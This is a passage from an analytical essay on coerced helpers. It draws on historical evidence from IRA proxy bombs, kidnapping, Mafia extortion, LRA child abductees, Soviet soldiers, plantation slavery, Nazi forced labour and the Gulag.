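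In its earlier operations, the IRA usually gave the driver and people nearby time to get away, so the taxi drivers' warnings did not necessarily defeat its purpose. If it only wanted a loud explosion outside a famous building, a driver who shouted as he ran still did most of what it needed. When it wanted to kill soldiers, it could not rely on the driver to stay silent, so it used chains and a door trigger. It then needed the driver's cooperation only for the journey, and an armed team followed Gillespie's van to make sure he completed it.

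The attacks also outraged Catholics, including some of the IRA's own sympathisers. The IRA lost support and called off several similar operations. A principal who coerces helpers may lose more from the public's reaction than from anything the helpers do.

FARC used the method in Colombia in January 2003 against three brothers, telling each that the others would die if he refused. One died along with six soldiers. Another survived with serious injuries when only part of his bomb exploded, and the third was still missing that December. As in Northern Ireland, the record covers only the people who set out with a bomb. A man who refused at home would be recorded as a murder victim if the gunmen shot him, and not recorded at all if they left him alone.

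### Paying a ransom

In an ordinary kidnapping the family hands over its own money, and the bargaining may take days, weeks or longer. The British National Crime Agency's *Kidnap and extortion* gives the example of a wealthy industrialist whose daughter's kidnappers demand £8 million and tell the family not to contact the police. The agency says the true extent of kidnapping is unknown. Any figure for how often families pay or tell the police therefore covers only reported or insured cases.

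A family can keep a ransom secret more easily than a bank employee can hide a theft. The employer will notice an empty vault by the end of the day, so the employee needs to explain himself before someone accuses him. Only the family misses the ransom, and they may never report it if the hostage comes home and the kidnappers have threatened to return.

A family will also pay only if it expects payment to help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the family thinks the hostage has a 20 per cent chance of surviving if it refuses. If kidnappers release 95 per cent of the hostages whose families pay, paying raises that chance by 75 percentage points. If they kill half of those hostages anyway, paying raises it by only 30 points, and the family has much less reason to pay. Kidnappers who expect to kidnap again therefore gain from releasing hostages once they are paid. A gang has less reason to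 do so if it plans only one kidnapping or if the hostage can identify its members.

This reasoning is incomplete, because a reputation for honesty depends on families finding out how earlier cases ended, and kidnappers tell families to keep quiet. Someone who sees many cases can supply that information. Anja Shortland, who studies the economics of ransoms, says in *Kidnap* (2019) that insurers largely play this role. They have an interest in bringing hostages home and in keeping ransoms from rising, since generous payments encourage more kidnappings.

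Reporting a kidnapping need not end the negotiation. The National Crime Agency's kidnap unit works covertly to secure the hostage's release, so a family can call it while appearing to obey the kidnappers, as the Ulster Bank official did. This secrecy also makes the order not to call the police hard to enforce. The family has to weigh the risk that the kidnappers will notice against the help the police could give, and it will probably be most reluctant to call where it suspects that local police work with the gang.

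### Protection money

Extortionists can keep demanding money for as long as a business exists. As calculated earlier, someone who expects many demands may do better to refuse at the start. Business owners often pay anyway, perhaps because each payment is small compared with the cost of a fire and they can always put off refusing until next month.

Few victims report extortion. The National Crime Agency says that fear keeps them silent and that retailers also worry about their reputation. Mexico's national victim survey, which asks a sample of households about crimes, including those they didn't report to the police, has for years found that well over nine in ten extortions never lead to an investigation. This figure doesn't show how many victims complied, because many of those extortions are phone calls from strangers, and it includes people who hung up and didn't report the call.

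A business owner who is alone in refusing to pay protection money can be killed for it. In January 1991 Libero Grassi, who owned a clothing factory in Palermo, published an open letter in the local newspaper, addressed to "Dear Extortionist", saying he would no longer pay the *pizzo*, as it is known in Sicily. Other business owners in the city declined to join him, and the Mafia shot him dead near his home that August.

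His position would have been different if others had joined him. Suppose, in another invented example, that paying costs a shop 5 a year, an attack costs it 100, and the Mafia can carry out only one attack a year without drawing too much police attention. A lone refuser expects to lose 100. If ten shops refuse and the Mafia picks one at random, each expects to lose 10, which is still worse than paying. With 50 refusers, each expects to lose 2. Refusing and paying cost the same at 20 refusers. Below that number, each owner does better to pay, although all of them would be better off if everyone stopped. The Mafia's sensible response is to attack whoever is organising the refusal, as it did with Grassi, so the first to refuse faces far more danger than the average refuser.

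Addiopizzo ("goodbye, pizzo"), a movement that young people started in Palermo in 2004, brought together businesses that publicly refused to pay and consumers who chose to shop with them, as in fair trade. Refusing together spreads the risk, and supporters' purchases partly offset it, so fewer refusers are needed before joining makes sense. In the example, extra sales worth 3 a year would lower that number from 20 shops to 13.

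Hundreds of businesses have since joined. Each public refusal leaves the next business that refuses less isolated, and gives the police a victim who is willing to talk. The movement's effect on extortion is much harder to judge. Shops that the Mafia was already leaving alone could join at little risk, so a low rate of attacks on members would not prove that membership protected them. The police had also arrested many Mafia leaders since Grassi's death, which would have made refusing safer even without the movement.

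## Abducted fighters in the Lord's Resistance Army

The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group that began fighting Uganda's government in the late 1980s, abducted people to carry loads and fight because hardly anybody wanted to join. Its leader, Joseph Kony, was a spirit medium from the Acholi people of northern Uganda, and he had little support even among the Acholi. The LRA started abducting young people on a large scale in the mid-1990s, when Sudan's government began giving Kony weapons and land for bases.

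According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *How child soldiers fare in peace*, the LRA abducted at least 60,000 young Ugandans between 1995 and 2004, and about 80 per cent eventually returned. This is unusually good data on coerced helpers because it covers both those who stayed and those who got away.

### An unusually fair sample

Researchers who compare soldiers with other people usually have to account for differences between those who enlist and those who don't. The LRA's method of recruitment largely avoided this problem, because its raiders moved between scattered homesteads in bands of about 15 and took the young people they found. *Women and Girls at War* (Annan, Blattman and colleagues, 2009) reports that volunteers were virtually unknown, and that a family's wealth and the parents' education and occupation did not predict which boys the raiders took. Abduction was less random for girls,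 because the raiders favoured those they found beautiful and those with better-educated mothers.

As a check, Beber and Blattman (2013) show in *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion* that the same household characteristics that failed to predict abduction did predict who joined a government militia. Abducted boys were therefore close to a random sample of boys of their age and district, unlike militiamen. Researchers can compare a 12-year-old abductee with a 25-year-old one without assuming that some trait led both to join.

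Both studies use the Survey of War Affected Youth. Its researchers drew 1,162 households from United Nations food-aid lists, found 88 per cent of them, and asked each to name every young person who had lived there in 1996, before most of the abductions. They then traced a random selection of the survivors, many of whom had moved. Between 2005 and 2007 they interviewed 741 males and 619 females, and 688 of the 1,360 had been abducted. Because they started with the young people living there in 1996, they could also count those who had never come back. In the districts they covered, the LRA had taken 47 per cent of young males and 26 per cent of young females for at least some time.

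### How they got out

Not all abductees who came home had escaped. The LRA often made adults carry loot for a few days and then let them go, and it tended to free small children. About 15 per cent of the abductees in the survey were released this way within two weeks. Beber and Blattman found that, of the rest, the Ugandan army rescued 7 per cent, 32 per cent escaped in the confusion of battle, and 61 per cent ran away at night or while looking for food.

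We can make a rough calculation by combining these figures with Beber and Blattman's estimate that 82 per cent of all abductees escaped and survived (their "escaped" evidently includes those the LRA released). The calculation assumes that the survey's proportions hold for everyone who came back.

| Outcome | Out of every 100 people abducted |
|---|---|
| Released by the LRA | 12 |
| Rescued by the army | 5 |
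| Escaped during a battle | 22 |
| Ran away at night or while foraging | 43 |
| Presumed dead | 17 |
| Still with the LRA | fewer than 1 |

About 65 of the 88 people whom the LRA did not release therefore escaped, or roughly three in four. The average abduction lasted about nine months, but many were very short. Among females, 46 per cent were out within two weeks and only 16 per cent stayed more than a year. The Stasi's informants usually served for years, though they lived at home and were not in combat.

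The LRA's abductees were very unreliable, and it lost most of them. It could withstand these losses because it could abduct more people, and by 2001 it still had thousands of fairly dedicated fighters. A person or group that needs particular people, or has to keep its work secret, could not replace its losses so easily.

### Why the LRA preferred the young

The LRA took 14-year-olds far more often than men in their twenties, who are stronger and easier to train. Beber and Blattman explain this with a model in which a leader gives a recruit a task and sees only whether it succeeds. A recruit of ability θ who makes an effort a succeeds with probability θa, and an adult has an ability of 1. The recruit stays as long as

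θa·G + (1 − θa)·B − θⁿa² ≥ u

G is what the recruit gets after a success and B is what he gets after a failure, and either can be a punishment. The third term is the cost of effort, which indoctrination (a larger n) lowers for children. The outside option is u. In the labour-coercion model discussed earlier, the employer used guns to worsen u. In this model, u also depends on what the recruit believes about his chances of escape and the welcome he would get at home.

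In the earlier worked example, a worse outside option let the employer halve the wage for success and still get the same effort. A rebel leader can get the same result if the recruit comes to believe that the army will shoot anyone who surrenders, even though nothing outside the camp has changed.

In this model, children fight less well than adults, so a leader prefers them only if they are easier to indoctrinate or have, or believe they have, worse alternatives. Punishment must also be a small burden on the leader. Blattman explains on his blog that if punishing is as much of a burden as rewarding, a leader always does better to pay able people. The burden was small for Kony because, unlike the IRA, he had almost no civilian support to lose, and his Sudanese backers did not mind what he did.

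The survey supports much of this. The table compares people the LRA abducted at ages 11 to 13 with those it abducted at 24 to 26. The rows on guns and propaganda cover only males.

| | Taken at 11–13 | Taken at 24–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Average stay | 12 months | 4.5 months |
| Wait before getting a gun | 4 months | 1.8 months |
| Received promises or political propaganda | 42% | 79% |
| Ever felt allegiance to the LRA | 34% | 22% |
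| Left by a planned escape | 49% | 61% |
| Knew where they were when they escaped | 38% | 49% |

Older recruits got guns sooner than younger ones and also left sooner. A long-serving bodyguard told the researchers that Kony wanted young soldiers because "the adults always escaped". The LRA's habit of releasing adult porters doesn't explain the pattern, because the published comparison of lengths of stay leaves out everyone the LRA released.

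Education seems to have had a similar effect to age. Annan and colleagues found that females stayed over a month less for each extra year of schooling. The LRA was also less likely to release educated girls, whom it wanted for nursing, radio communication and record-keeping. So the recruits with the most useful skills were among the quickest to leave. This is a correlation among survivors, and schooling may reflect something else, such as having a better-off family to go back to.

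### Violence meant to close the way home

Only 5 per cent of the abductees received a material reward, usually extra food. The LRA relied on beatings and threats, and on convincing recruits that they could not go back. It forced 26 per cent of the abductees to harm or kill a civilian, 23 per cent to abuse dead bodies, which is a grave taboo among the Acholi, and 12 per cent to kill a relative or close friend. Commanders then told them that their communities would cast them out. The LRA was more likely to do this to younger recruits.

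Being forced to kill gave a fighter a reason to fear leaving even when no one was guarding him. How well this worked is hard to measure. Beber and Blattman do not estimate whether people whom the LRA had forced to kill stayed longer than others, and a simple comparison would mislead, since people who stayed longer had more time to be forced to kill. Everyone who told the researchers about these acts had come home, so complicity at most delayed their leaving. It may have kept some others from ever returning.

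Their fear of rejection was also mostly mistaken. Nearly everyone who got out went home. Annan and colleagues found that 32 per cent of the males and 44 per cent of the females had some trouble with neighbours, such as insults or fear, but only 3 and 6 per cent still did at the time of the interview. Lasting trouble within the family was about as rare. People who had committed more violence had more trouble, so the commanders' warnings were partly true, but life outside the LRA was far better than they described.

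Of the recruits, 31 per cent had felt allegiance to the LRA or Kony at some time, rising to 63 per cent among those who stayed more than two months. One of them, who spent two years with the group, said that "for a point I forgot the survival and became a part of them". Hempel thought that a frightened informant might become a convinced one in the same way. In the LRA the conviction tended not to last. Former abductees described a moment when they realised that the promised victory and wealth were not coming, or noticed that the people abducted before them had all gone.

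### Amnesty and the radio

In 2000 Uganda's government offered an amnesty to everyone in the LRA except its most senior officers. The offer made leaving more attractive, but only to fighters who knew about it and believed it. Interviews suggest that Kony immediately banned his troops from owning radios and hid the offer even from officers. Commanders told anyone who found out that it was a trick and that the Ugandan army would kill them.

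Ugandan organisations began broadcasting messages of welcome and amnesty the same year. Returned abductees taught younger relatives and neighbours how to escape, and hunters taught them to navigate by the shapes of rock formations. One rebel commander said that by 2004 the LRA had ordered a halt to new abductions because its commanders feared that new recruits would tell the others about the amnesty and cause mass desertion.

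If he was right, what the recruits knew made them dangerous to the LRA before they had done anything. That is a striking claim to rest on one man's testimony. The Ugandan army had also driven the LRA out of its Sudanese bases in 2002, and two years of heavy fighting had weakened it, which could explain the end of the raids even without the radio broadcasts. The broadcasts may have mattered most because they let people inside the group check what their commanders said against another source.

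### The missing dead

The survey has a serious gap because it could not include abductees who had died. A fifth of the abducted males never returned, compared with 4 per cent of the females, and nearly all of those missing must have died. Some died in battle, and others because they tried to escape. The LRA punished escape attempts with beatings or death, and often made other abductees carry out the punishment.

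This affects the escape rate, but most people did not stay under either extreme assumption. If none of the 17 dead in the first table had tried to leave, about 74 per cent of the people the LRA wanted to keep escaped. If all 17 died trying, about 93 per cent either escaped or died in the attempt. The true figure lies somewhere between the two.

The data leave out fighters who died, which is a bigger problem for the comparison by age. Beber and Blattman argue that selective deaths probably make the difference between young and old look too small, because children were less skilled and so more likely to die. The bias could also run the other way. If boys who tried to escape early were caught and killed more often than men who did, the surviving boys would be the ones who had waited, and boys' stays would look too long.

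Suppose that half of 100 boys try to escape after one month and half after 17, for an average of nine months. If 20 of the early ones die in the attempt, the average among the survivors rises to 11. Even this extreme pattern of deaths adds only two months to the average, while the gap between the youngest and oldest groups in the table is seven and a half months. So the age difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

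The answers are less reliable, because people living among the LRA's victims had reason to play down their loyalty to it and to describe their departure as an escape. The researchers also failed to find 9 per cent of the surviving abducted males they looked for and 18 per cent of the females, and these may include people who could not face going home.

### Frightened soldiers and willing ones

The survey cannot show how a willing LRA fighter would have behaved, because there were hardly any. Conventional armies allow a closer comparison. *Fighting for Tyranny* (Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov, 2022) covers almost 12 million Soviet soldiers of the Second World War. The Soviet Union drafted nearly all men of military age, so these were not volunteers either, but some had much more reason to fear the state. The researchers counted the political arrests made before the war within 10 km of each soldier's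 birthplace, and compared men born close together.

Where there had been 32 arrests instead of none, a soldier was 1.8 percentage points more likely to be killed or wounded, against an average of 21.4 per cent. His chance of a medal for bravery was 0.7 points lower (average 17.9 per cent), and his chance of "fleeing" was about 0.4 points lower (average 25.6 per cent). A second method, comparing soldiers on either side of regional borders, gave effects in the same directions and several times as large.

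The evidence that soldiers from repressed places showed less initiative is stronger than the evidence that they fled less. The fall in flight is small and statistically significant only at the 90 per cent level. It also depends on counting missing men as having fled, which is defensible because Soviet officers often reported captured men as missing. The first method found a slight increase in outright desertion, defection and treason, which were rare, but this result did not hold up in further checks. Rozenas and colleagues could not completely rule out that the army sent these men to more dangerous places and denied them medals, but they found no sign of this in the units the men joined or the promotions they received.

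*Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (Lyall and Zhukov, 2025) examines threats during the war itself. Soviet secret-police officers served alongside army divisions to catch and punish men who ran. Doubling their number in a division was associated with about two fewer soldiers missing and about three more killed each month, and with fewer medals. The officers tended to go where the army expected men to run, so they may have prevented more men from running away than these figures suggest.

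Two similar divisions fought side by side near Leningrad in 1941, one with 57 of these officers and the other with only one. In October, prisoners made up 3.7 per cent of the first division's recorded cases and 20.2 per cent of the second's. A much larger share of the first division's men were killed, and it kept launching costly attacks, while the second launched one counterattack in six weeks. The second division's commanders feared that advancing would give their men more chances to slip away. A principal with unreliable helpers may therefore avoid tasks it could not supervise, and those tasks are never counted as failures.

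Across 75 wars since 1939, armies that posted troops behind their own lines to stop retreats won 28 per cent of the time and lost 42 per cent, while other armies won 37 per cent and lost 30 per cent. Lyall and Zhukov do not claim that this practice caused the defeats, since armies that are already losing may be the most likely to adopt it.

None of this evidence compares forced soldiers with volunteers in the same unit, and there are not yet figures from current wars that do. The Moscow Times' *I'd Never Make It Home Alive* (2026) reports leaked data showing that at least 50,000 Russian soldiers have fled since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A growing number are conscripts who say the army forced them into contracts they had never agreed to sign. Comparing their desertion rate with that of men who signed for the money would require knowing how many of each served, and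 for how long.

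## Forced labour on plantations, in wartime Germany and in the Gulag

Employers of forced labourers could measure failure more precisely than armies, which see it when frightened soldiers run away or surrender. These employers weighed the cotton, counted the shells and compared each day's work with a quota. Their records are the best evidence on underperformance, and the results vary widely. Enslaved people on American cotton plantations seem to have produced more than free farmers, while prisoners in Soviet camps produced less than half as much as other workers.

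### American cotton

In 1974 the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman published *Time on the Cross*, still the best-known argument that coerced labour can be highly productive. They calculated that Southern slave farms got about 35 per cent more output than Northern family farms from the same amount of land, labour and capital. They put this down largely to gang labour on the bigger plantations. Planters split a job such as sowing into steps and gave each to a different group, so everyone had to keep up with the people in front, and a driver set the pace.

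Fogel and Engerman also thought that planters whipped people less than most readers assumed. They calculated a rate of about 0.7 whippings per enslaved worker per year from the diary of Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana planter. Herbert Gutman replied that the same entries meant a whipping on the plantation every four or five days. Gutman's figure is the better guide to the threat, since everyone who watched a whipping learned that they might be whipped for slacking.

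Other critics disputed the 35 per cent figure. Gavin Wright pointed out that Fogel and Engerman had measured output in dollars and used the 1860 census, which recorded an exceptionally large cotton crop at a time of strong demand. Slaveholders planted more cotton than small farmers, who tended to grow their own food first, so slave farms looked efficient partly because cotton was paying well.

Cotton also made better use of women and children. Claudia Goldin and Kenneth Sokoloff, cited in Olmstead and Rhode (2020), found that women's output came much closer to men's in cotton than in grain. A cotton planter would therefore get more from a whole family's field work than a wheat farmer could, even without threats.

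Enslaved gangs have no good comparison group of free workers, because free people avoided gang work when they could. After emancipation, planters tried to keep the gangs going by paying wages, but most freed families held out for plots of their own. This suggests that planters had been getting a kind of effort that money could not easily buy, but it does not show how much of the extra output came from that effort.

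### Seeds or whips

Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, used the records of 142 plantations and found that the average picker's daily haul grew about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. They attribute most of this increase to new varieties of cotton.

The historian Edward Baptist attributes the rise in the amount of cotton enslaved people picked to violence. He argues that overseers weighed each person's cotton in the evening, whipped anyone who had fallen short of a personal quota, and then raised the quota. In *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”*, Baptist (2015) defended this view against critics who had built on Olmstead and Rhode's work. In *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism*, Olmstead and Rhode (2018) accused Baptist and two other historians of mishandling the evidence.

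Picking cotton is close to an ideal task for an overseer who relies on threats, because a single weighing shows how much each person has picked. But people picking cotton in 1801 also faced the whip. If violence explains the whole increase in picking rates, they must have been working at about a quarter of the pace that later overseers could force.

Pseudoerasmus (2014), in the economic history blog post *Baptism by Blood Cotton*, compares cotton with Caribbean sugar. Sugar planters ran a very harsh gang system before 1800, yet labour productivity seems to have grown little or not at all. This counts against the idea that brutality alone produces steady productivity growth, although the planters may already have driven people as hard as they could. Pseudoerasmus also notes that cotton picking rates in the 1850s varied widely around an average of about 100 pounds a day, and that the differences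 between plantations had grown. That fits poorly with the idea that owners across the South had adopted the same scientific method of driving pickers.

Differences between regions are harder to interpret. Olmstead and Rhode (2010) report in *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* that output per worker in 1840 was twice as high in the newer cotton states as in the older ones. Better soil, better seed or harsher overseers could explain the gap.

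Better seed and the whip probably reinforced each other. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer coerces more when labour is worth more to him, and better seed made every picker more valuable. If new varieties tripled what people could pick with the same effort, and they also worked a third harder, the daily haul would rise fourfold. Seed seems to explain more of the growth than the whip does, but the whip helps to explain why enslaved people picked so fast for somebody else's profit.

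An American slaveholder also had a financial reason to keep the people he enslaved alive and fit. *Life in the Gulag*, which compares Southern slavery with the Soviet camps, stresses that he owned the worker's resale value as well as the crop. Most German firms and Soviet camp bosses had no such stake in the people who worked for them.

### Foreign workers in wartime Germany

Almost nine million foreigners were working in Germany towards the end of the Second World War. In *Forced Labor in the Third Reich*, Spoerer (2010) estimates that about 13.5 million worked there over the whole war, of whom only 10 to 20 per cent came willingly. Most of the workers were civilians, and the rest were prisoners of war or concentration camp inmates. The Nazis ranked them by race. In principle, Dutch and French civilians earned the same wages as Germans. Poles and *Ostarbeiter*, civilians from the occupied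 Soviet Union, took home very little, and the *Ostarbeiter* were nearly always hungry.

Running away was less of a problem for the Germans than they had expected. They put the first *Ostarbeiter* behind barbed wire under guard in early 1942 but decided within months that direct guarding was unnecessary. The workers' homes were under German occupation or on the far side of the front, so they had nowhere to go. Many of those who did run were only looking for a more bearable job elsewhere in Germany. Some women got out by becoming pregnant, since the authorities sent pregnant workers home until late 1942, when they realised what was happening.

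Estimates of how much forced workers produced in wartime Germany are rough. Anti-Dismal (2012), an economics blog, quotes a study that gives two. The historian Hans Pfahlmann estimated that prisoners of war were on average 80 per cent as productive as German civilians, and Spoerer reported 80 to 90 per cent for skilled Frenchmen on farms. According to the study, nobody had examined the subject consistently, and Pfahlmann's average does not account for differences between nationalities or over time. In 1944 half of the French prisoners worked in agriculture, while three-quarters of the Soviet prisoners worked in industry. By January 1945 almost half of all the prisoners were Soviet.

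The French farm workers are the most useful group for judging the effect of unwillingness, because they knew the work and were comparatively well fed. They produced 10 to 20 per cent less than German workers, and language problems and unfamiliar farms must explain part of that gap. Resentment therefore seems to have reduced their output rather little. But the army had drafted many of the fittest Germans, so a young Frenchman's output may have looked good compared with that of the Germans who remained.

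### Hunger and will

Hunger makes it almost impossible to measure how willing the workers at the bottom of the racial ranking were. Spoerer reports that the Germans came to recognise that better food and higher pay raised output disproportionately. A calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows why this might happen. Suppose a man needs 1,800 calories a day to stay alive, and a full shift of heavy labour burns another 1,800. On 2,250 calories he has 450 left for work, enough for a quarter of a shift. If his employer raises the ration by a fifth, to 2,700, he has 900 left and can do half a shift, twice as much work, without wasting away.

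The chemical company I.G. Farben slowly learned that force got little work out of prisoners at Monowitz, a camp beside the factory it was building near Auschwitz. Of about 35,000 prisoners who worked for the company there, between 23,000 and 30,000 died. Prisoners did as little as possible to save their strength, and driving all of them harder would have taken many more guards. In 1942 the managers suggested rewards, in a plan they called *Frauen, Fressen, Freiheit* ("women, chow, freedom"). The SS approved the plan in May 1943 but removed the offer of freedom.

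Prisoners who worked well received camp money, which they could spend on writing paper, toothpowder or a visit to a brothel, but not on food. The scheme didn't raise productivity as the company had hoped, and other chemical firms in the region got the same result. Their representatives didn't say openly until late 1944 that output depended on food, not money. They then decided to feed prisoners according to their work, which would have starved the weakest, but the Red Army arrived soon afterwards.

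The failed bonus offered almost nothing that a starving man needed, so the prisoners' indifference to it does not show that they were too hostile to respond to rewards.

The prices that firms paid for prisoners are further, though weak, evidence of how much the prisoners produced. From October 1942 the SS charged 4 Reichsmarks a day for women and unskilled men and 6 for skilled men, or 45 to 65 per cent of a German worker's pay. Firms that asked for prisoners at that price, and housed them as well, presumably expected work worth at least that much. But the state set the fee, and few other workers were available by then. Some firms also wanted prisoners to dig tunnels to protect their machinery from bombing, whatever the labour cost.

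Employers had more reason to keep prisoners alive when the work required skill. I.G. Farben could send sick construction prisoners back to Auschwitz and exchange them for others under its agreement with the SS, so it had little reason to keep them alive. Factory work took several weeks to learn, so a firm that killed a trained prisoner had to train another. Spoerer's rule of thumb is that the more skill a job required, the better the prisoner's chance of surviving.

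### Sabotage

German security officials feared that foreign workers would wreck the factories. Spoerer cites a postwar estimate that foreigners committed about 6,800 acts of sabotage a year, made by the official who had dealt with foreigners at the Reich Security Main Office, which ran the Gestapo. Even if only five million foreigners worked in Germany in a typical year, that is one act for every 735 of them. The office attributed nearly all of these acts to personal rather than political motives, although it was usually quick to suspect conspiracies.

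A count like this includes only the acts that officials noticed and classed as sabotage, and Spoerer observes that historians know little about the successful ones. It probably also includes accidents by starving workers on unfamiliar machines. Government offices and firms destroyed huge numbers of labour records shortly before Allied troops arrived, so the count is hard to check.

The best-known case is the Mittelwerk, an underground factory in central Germany. From August 1943, prisoners from the Dora concentration camp built tunnels there and then assembled V-1 flying bombs and V-2 rockets. Within six months, over 6,000 died or went to their deaths in other camps, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Slave Labor*.

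Treatment improved a little once rocket production started. Smithsonian Magazine's *Wonder Weapons and Slave Labor* (2020) gives several reasons for the lower death rate, including new barracks above ground, the end of the tunnelling and the need for good-quality work. The university's account puts deaths at 995 over seven months of 1944. In the same period the Gestapo watched the prisoners more closely, and the camp authorities publicly hanged some of them for "sabotage". Assembling rockets requires care, and the SS responded with slightly better conditions and a more visible threat of punishment.

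Spoerer reports that prisoners at Dora founded an international resistance organisation and sabotaged production. They took the propaganda about miracle weapons seriously and thought the rockets might decide the war, which would have ended their hope of release and endangered their families. This gave them a stronger reason to risk sabotage than prisoners sewing uniforms had. The drivers whom the IRA sent out with bombs also tended to resist when obeying would have killed people.

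Many V-1s and V-2s missed their targets, but that doesn't show how many the prisoners sabotaged. The V-2 was a new and hurried design, and some rockets broke up in flight because of engineering faults. The prisoners who assembled it were also exhausted and had little training. Suppose that 30 rockets in 100 failed, and that 20 would have failed even if willing, well-fed workers had built them. The other 10 failures could come from hunger, inexperience, sabotage or any mixture of them, and the wreckage would look much the same.

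Prisoners and German engineers both had reasons to emphasise sabotage, since prisoners could be proud of it and engineers could use it to excuse bad designs. Spoerer cites a work by Walter Bartel, an East German historian who had led the communist underground at the Buchenwald camp and whose state honoured that kind of resistance. It seems safe to say that sabotage happened at Dora, and that nobody can say how often.

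### The Soviet camps

The Gulag was the Soviet agency that ran the labour camps, and many people also use the name for the camps. The camps held 2.5 million prisoners at their peak in the early 1950s. Soviet historians could not write about the Gulag's economy until the late 1980s. The historian Khlevnyuk found that even the interior ministry relied on a book that two critics had published in the West in 1947. The ministry translated it and typed four copies for its leaders.

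*The Economics of Forced Labor* (2003), edited by Paul Gregory and Valery Lazarev, draws on archives that have since opened. In *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag*, Gregory explains that Soviet leaders hoped close supervision would make prisoners as productive as free workers, at little more than the cost of keeping them alive. But according to the blog Window on Eurasia (2019), the historian Leonid Borodkin believes prisoners were at best less than half as productive as people in the rest of the Soviet economy.

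Supervision became more expensive as well. Gregory gives these figures for the beginning of each year:

| Year | Prisoners (millions) | Guards (thousands) | Guards per 100 prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 1.9 | 107 | 5.6 |
| 1947 | 1.7 | 91 | 5.3 |
| 1951 | 2.5 | 223 | 8.9 |
| 1953 | 2.5 | 257 | 10.2 |

If Borodkin is right, ten prisoners and their guard did the work of fewer than five free people in the early 1950s. Many guards were themselves prisoners, so this overstates how many free people the camps took from other work, but it also leaves out administrators. Moving prisoners between worksites made them harder to guard, so the Gulag had to choose between using them flexibly and preventing escapes. Remote camps made escape harder and security cheaper.

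Poor food and the harsh conditions of the far north, as well as unwillingness, held down the output of prisoners building railways and mines. The free workers in the comparison were not very free, either. From 1940, Soviet law made it a crime to quit a job without permission. *Coercion versus Motivation*, Borodkin's chapter with Simon Ertz in Gregory and Lazarev's volume, quotes a 1950 report from the nickel works at Norilsk, in the Arctic. In it, the director counted 25,000 "free" workers, about 20,000 of whom were former convicts, exiles or forced settlers. Many could not leave the city.

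Norilsk allows one rough comparison within a single enterprise, where free workers and prisoners worked to the same quotas. In 1943 about 32 per cent of its free workers were Stakhanovites, the Soviet title for people who greatly exceeded their quotas, compared with 18 per cent of its prisoners. But prisoners did the most exhausting jobs, especially in construction, and free workers held most of the technical posts, so the difference in willingness was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

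Norilsk was also an unusually good camp. Doctors chose healthier prisoners for it, and its death rate averaged 5.5 per cent in 1942 and 1943, when a quarter of all camp prisoners died each year. Its managers made up for a shortage of workers in 1942 by taking away rest days, and the average prisoner in production or construction worked 349 days that year. Managers could enforce long hours much more easily than hard work, and prisoners found ways to exploit this.

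### Faked work

Gulag prisoners called faked work *tufta*. Borodkin and Ertz describe it as a hidden form of refusal, in which people pretended to work instead of openly declining. Every camp administration fought it constantly, but few documents discuss it. One exception is a Norilsk report stating that the amount of work done on some projects had been "artificially inflated".

The Gulag system gave people at several levels a reason to lie about output. A brigade, or work team, often shared rewards and punishments, so one weak member could reduce everyone's food. Its leader answered for the quota and received better rations and clothing if the brigade did well. The camp director had his own plan to fulfil. If a clerk credited a brigade with 110 cubic metres of earth when it had dug 80, the prisoners ate better and each official above them had a better figure to report. Only the state lost,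 and nobody from Moscow would come to check the measurements.

Heavy punishment gave people a reason to hide failure, as it does with frightened informants. A planter could weigh the cotton each person picked, but a Soviet minister had to rely on reports from a chain of people who all feared the consequences of bad news. Because some output was faked, prisoners' true productivity was probably lower than the records suggest. Free enterprises padded their figures too, so it is unclear how this affects the comparison between forced and free labour.

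### From punishment to rewards

Camp bosses could put a prisoner in an isolation cell for 20 days, stop his letters for six months or cut his food. Cutting food was the most obvious threat, but it often left prisoners able to do less work. In the earlier example, reducing a man's ration from 2,700 calories to 2,250 halves the work he can sustain. He then misses his quota by more, which brings another cut. At Norilsk, reduced rations led to dysentery and tuberculosis, and managers learned to cut rations cautiously.

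Managers also used food as a reward, but this could amount to a threat to withhold it. In 1937, to save money on cash bonuses, managers at Norilsk took 400 grams of bread out of the basic ration and renamed it "bonus bread", so prisoners who didn't earn the bonus would get less bread than before.

The most powerful reward was early release. In the 1930s a prisoner who exceeded his quota earned credits that shortened his sentence. But this meant the camps were losing their best workers after a half or a third of their terms. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, abolished the credits in 1939 and cancelled those already earned. A few prisoners could still win shorter sentences by special decision.

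Cancelling the old credits presumably did lasting damage, because a prisoner works harder for a promise of release only if he believes it, and anyone who had seen years of credit cancelled had good reason to doubt the next promise. At Norilsk, officials told some prisoners shortly before their release that they had a second term to serve, with almost no explanation.

In 1948 the camps began to reintroduce credits, which shortened prisoners' sentences, and Norilsk received them in May 1950. Within three weeks its managers complained that the scale demanded superhuman effort in the Arctic, and asked for a more generous one. Under their version, a miner earned the top credit of three days for each day worked by reaching 121 per cent of his quota, while other prisoners in the metallurgical plants needed 136 per cent. The director began using this scale more than a year before Moscow formally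 approved it. He is unlikely to have taken that risk if he had thought threats were enough.

Money played a small part in the Gulag until April 1950, when the interior ministry introduced wages in most camps. Before then, bonuses at Norilsk averaged about two roubles a day, and managers cut them whenever they needed to report lower costs. By 1952 the average working prisoner at Norilsk received about 225 roubles a month after deductions, around 15 per cent of what a civilian earned in a comparable job. More than 270 prisoners received over 1,000 roubles a month, while over 8,000 received less than 75.

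A 1952 inspection of the Norilsk camp found that wages had been "a major incentive for most inmates to raise productivity". The camp's deputy director agreed, and said that skilled prisoners especially were working much more efficiently. Both statements come from officials who had reason to praise a reform they were running. The camp also introduced wages and release credits within weeks of each other, so nobody can separate their effects. Still, camp managers kept moving towards rewards, even though they had more freedom to punish than almost any other employer.

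*Forced Labor in Soviet Industry*, another chapter in the volume, makes a similar point about ordinary factories, where the state kept using material incentives even while it imprisoned people for leaving their jobs without permission.

### The imprisoned engineers

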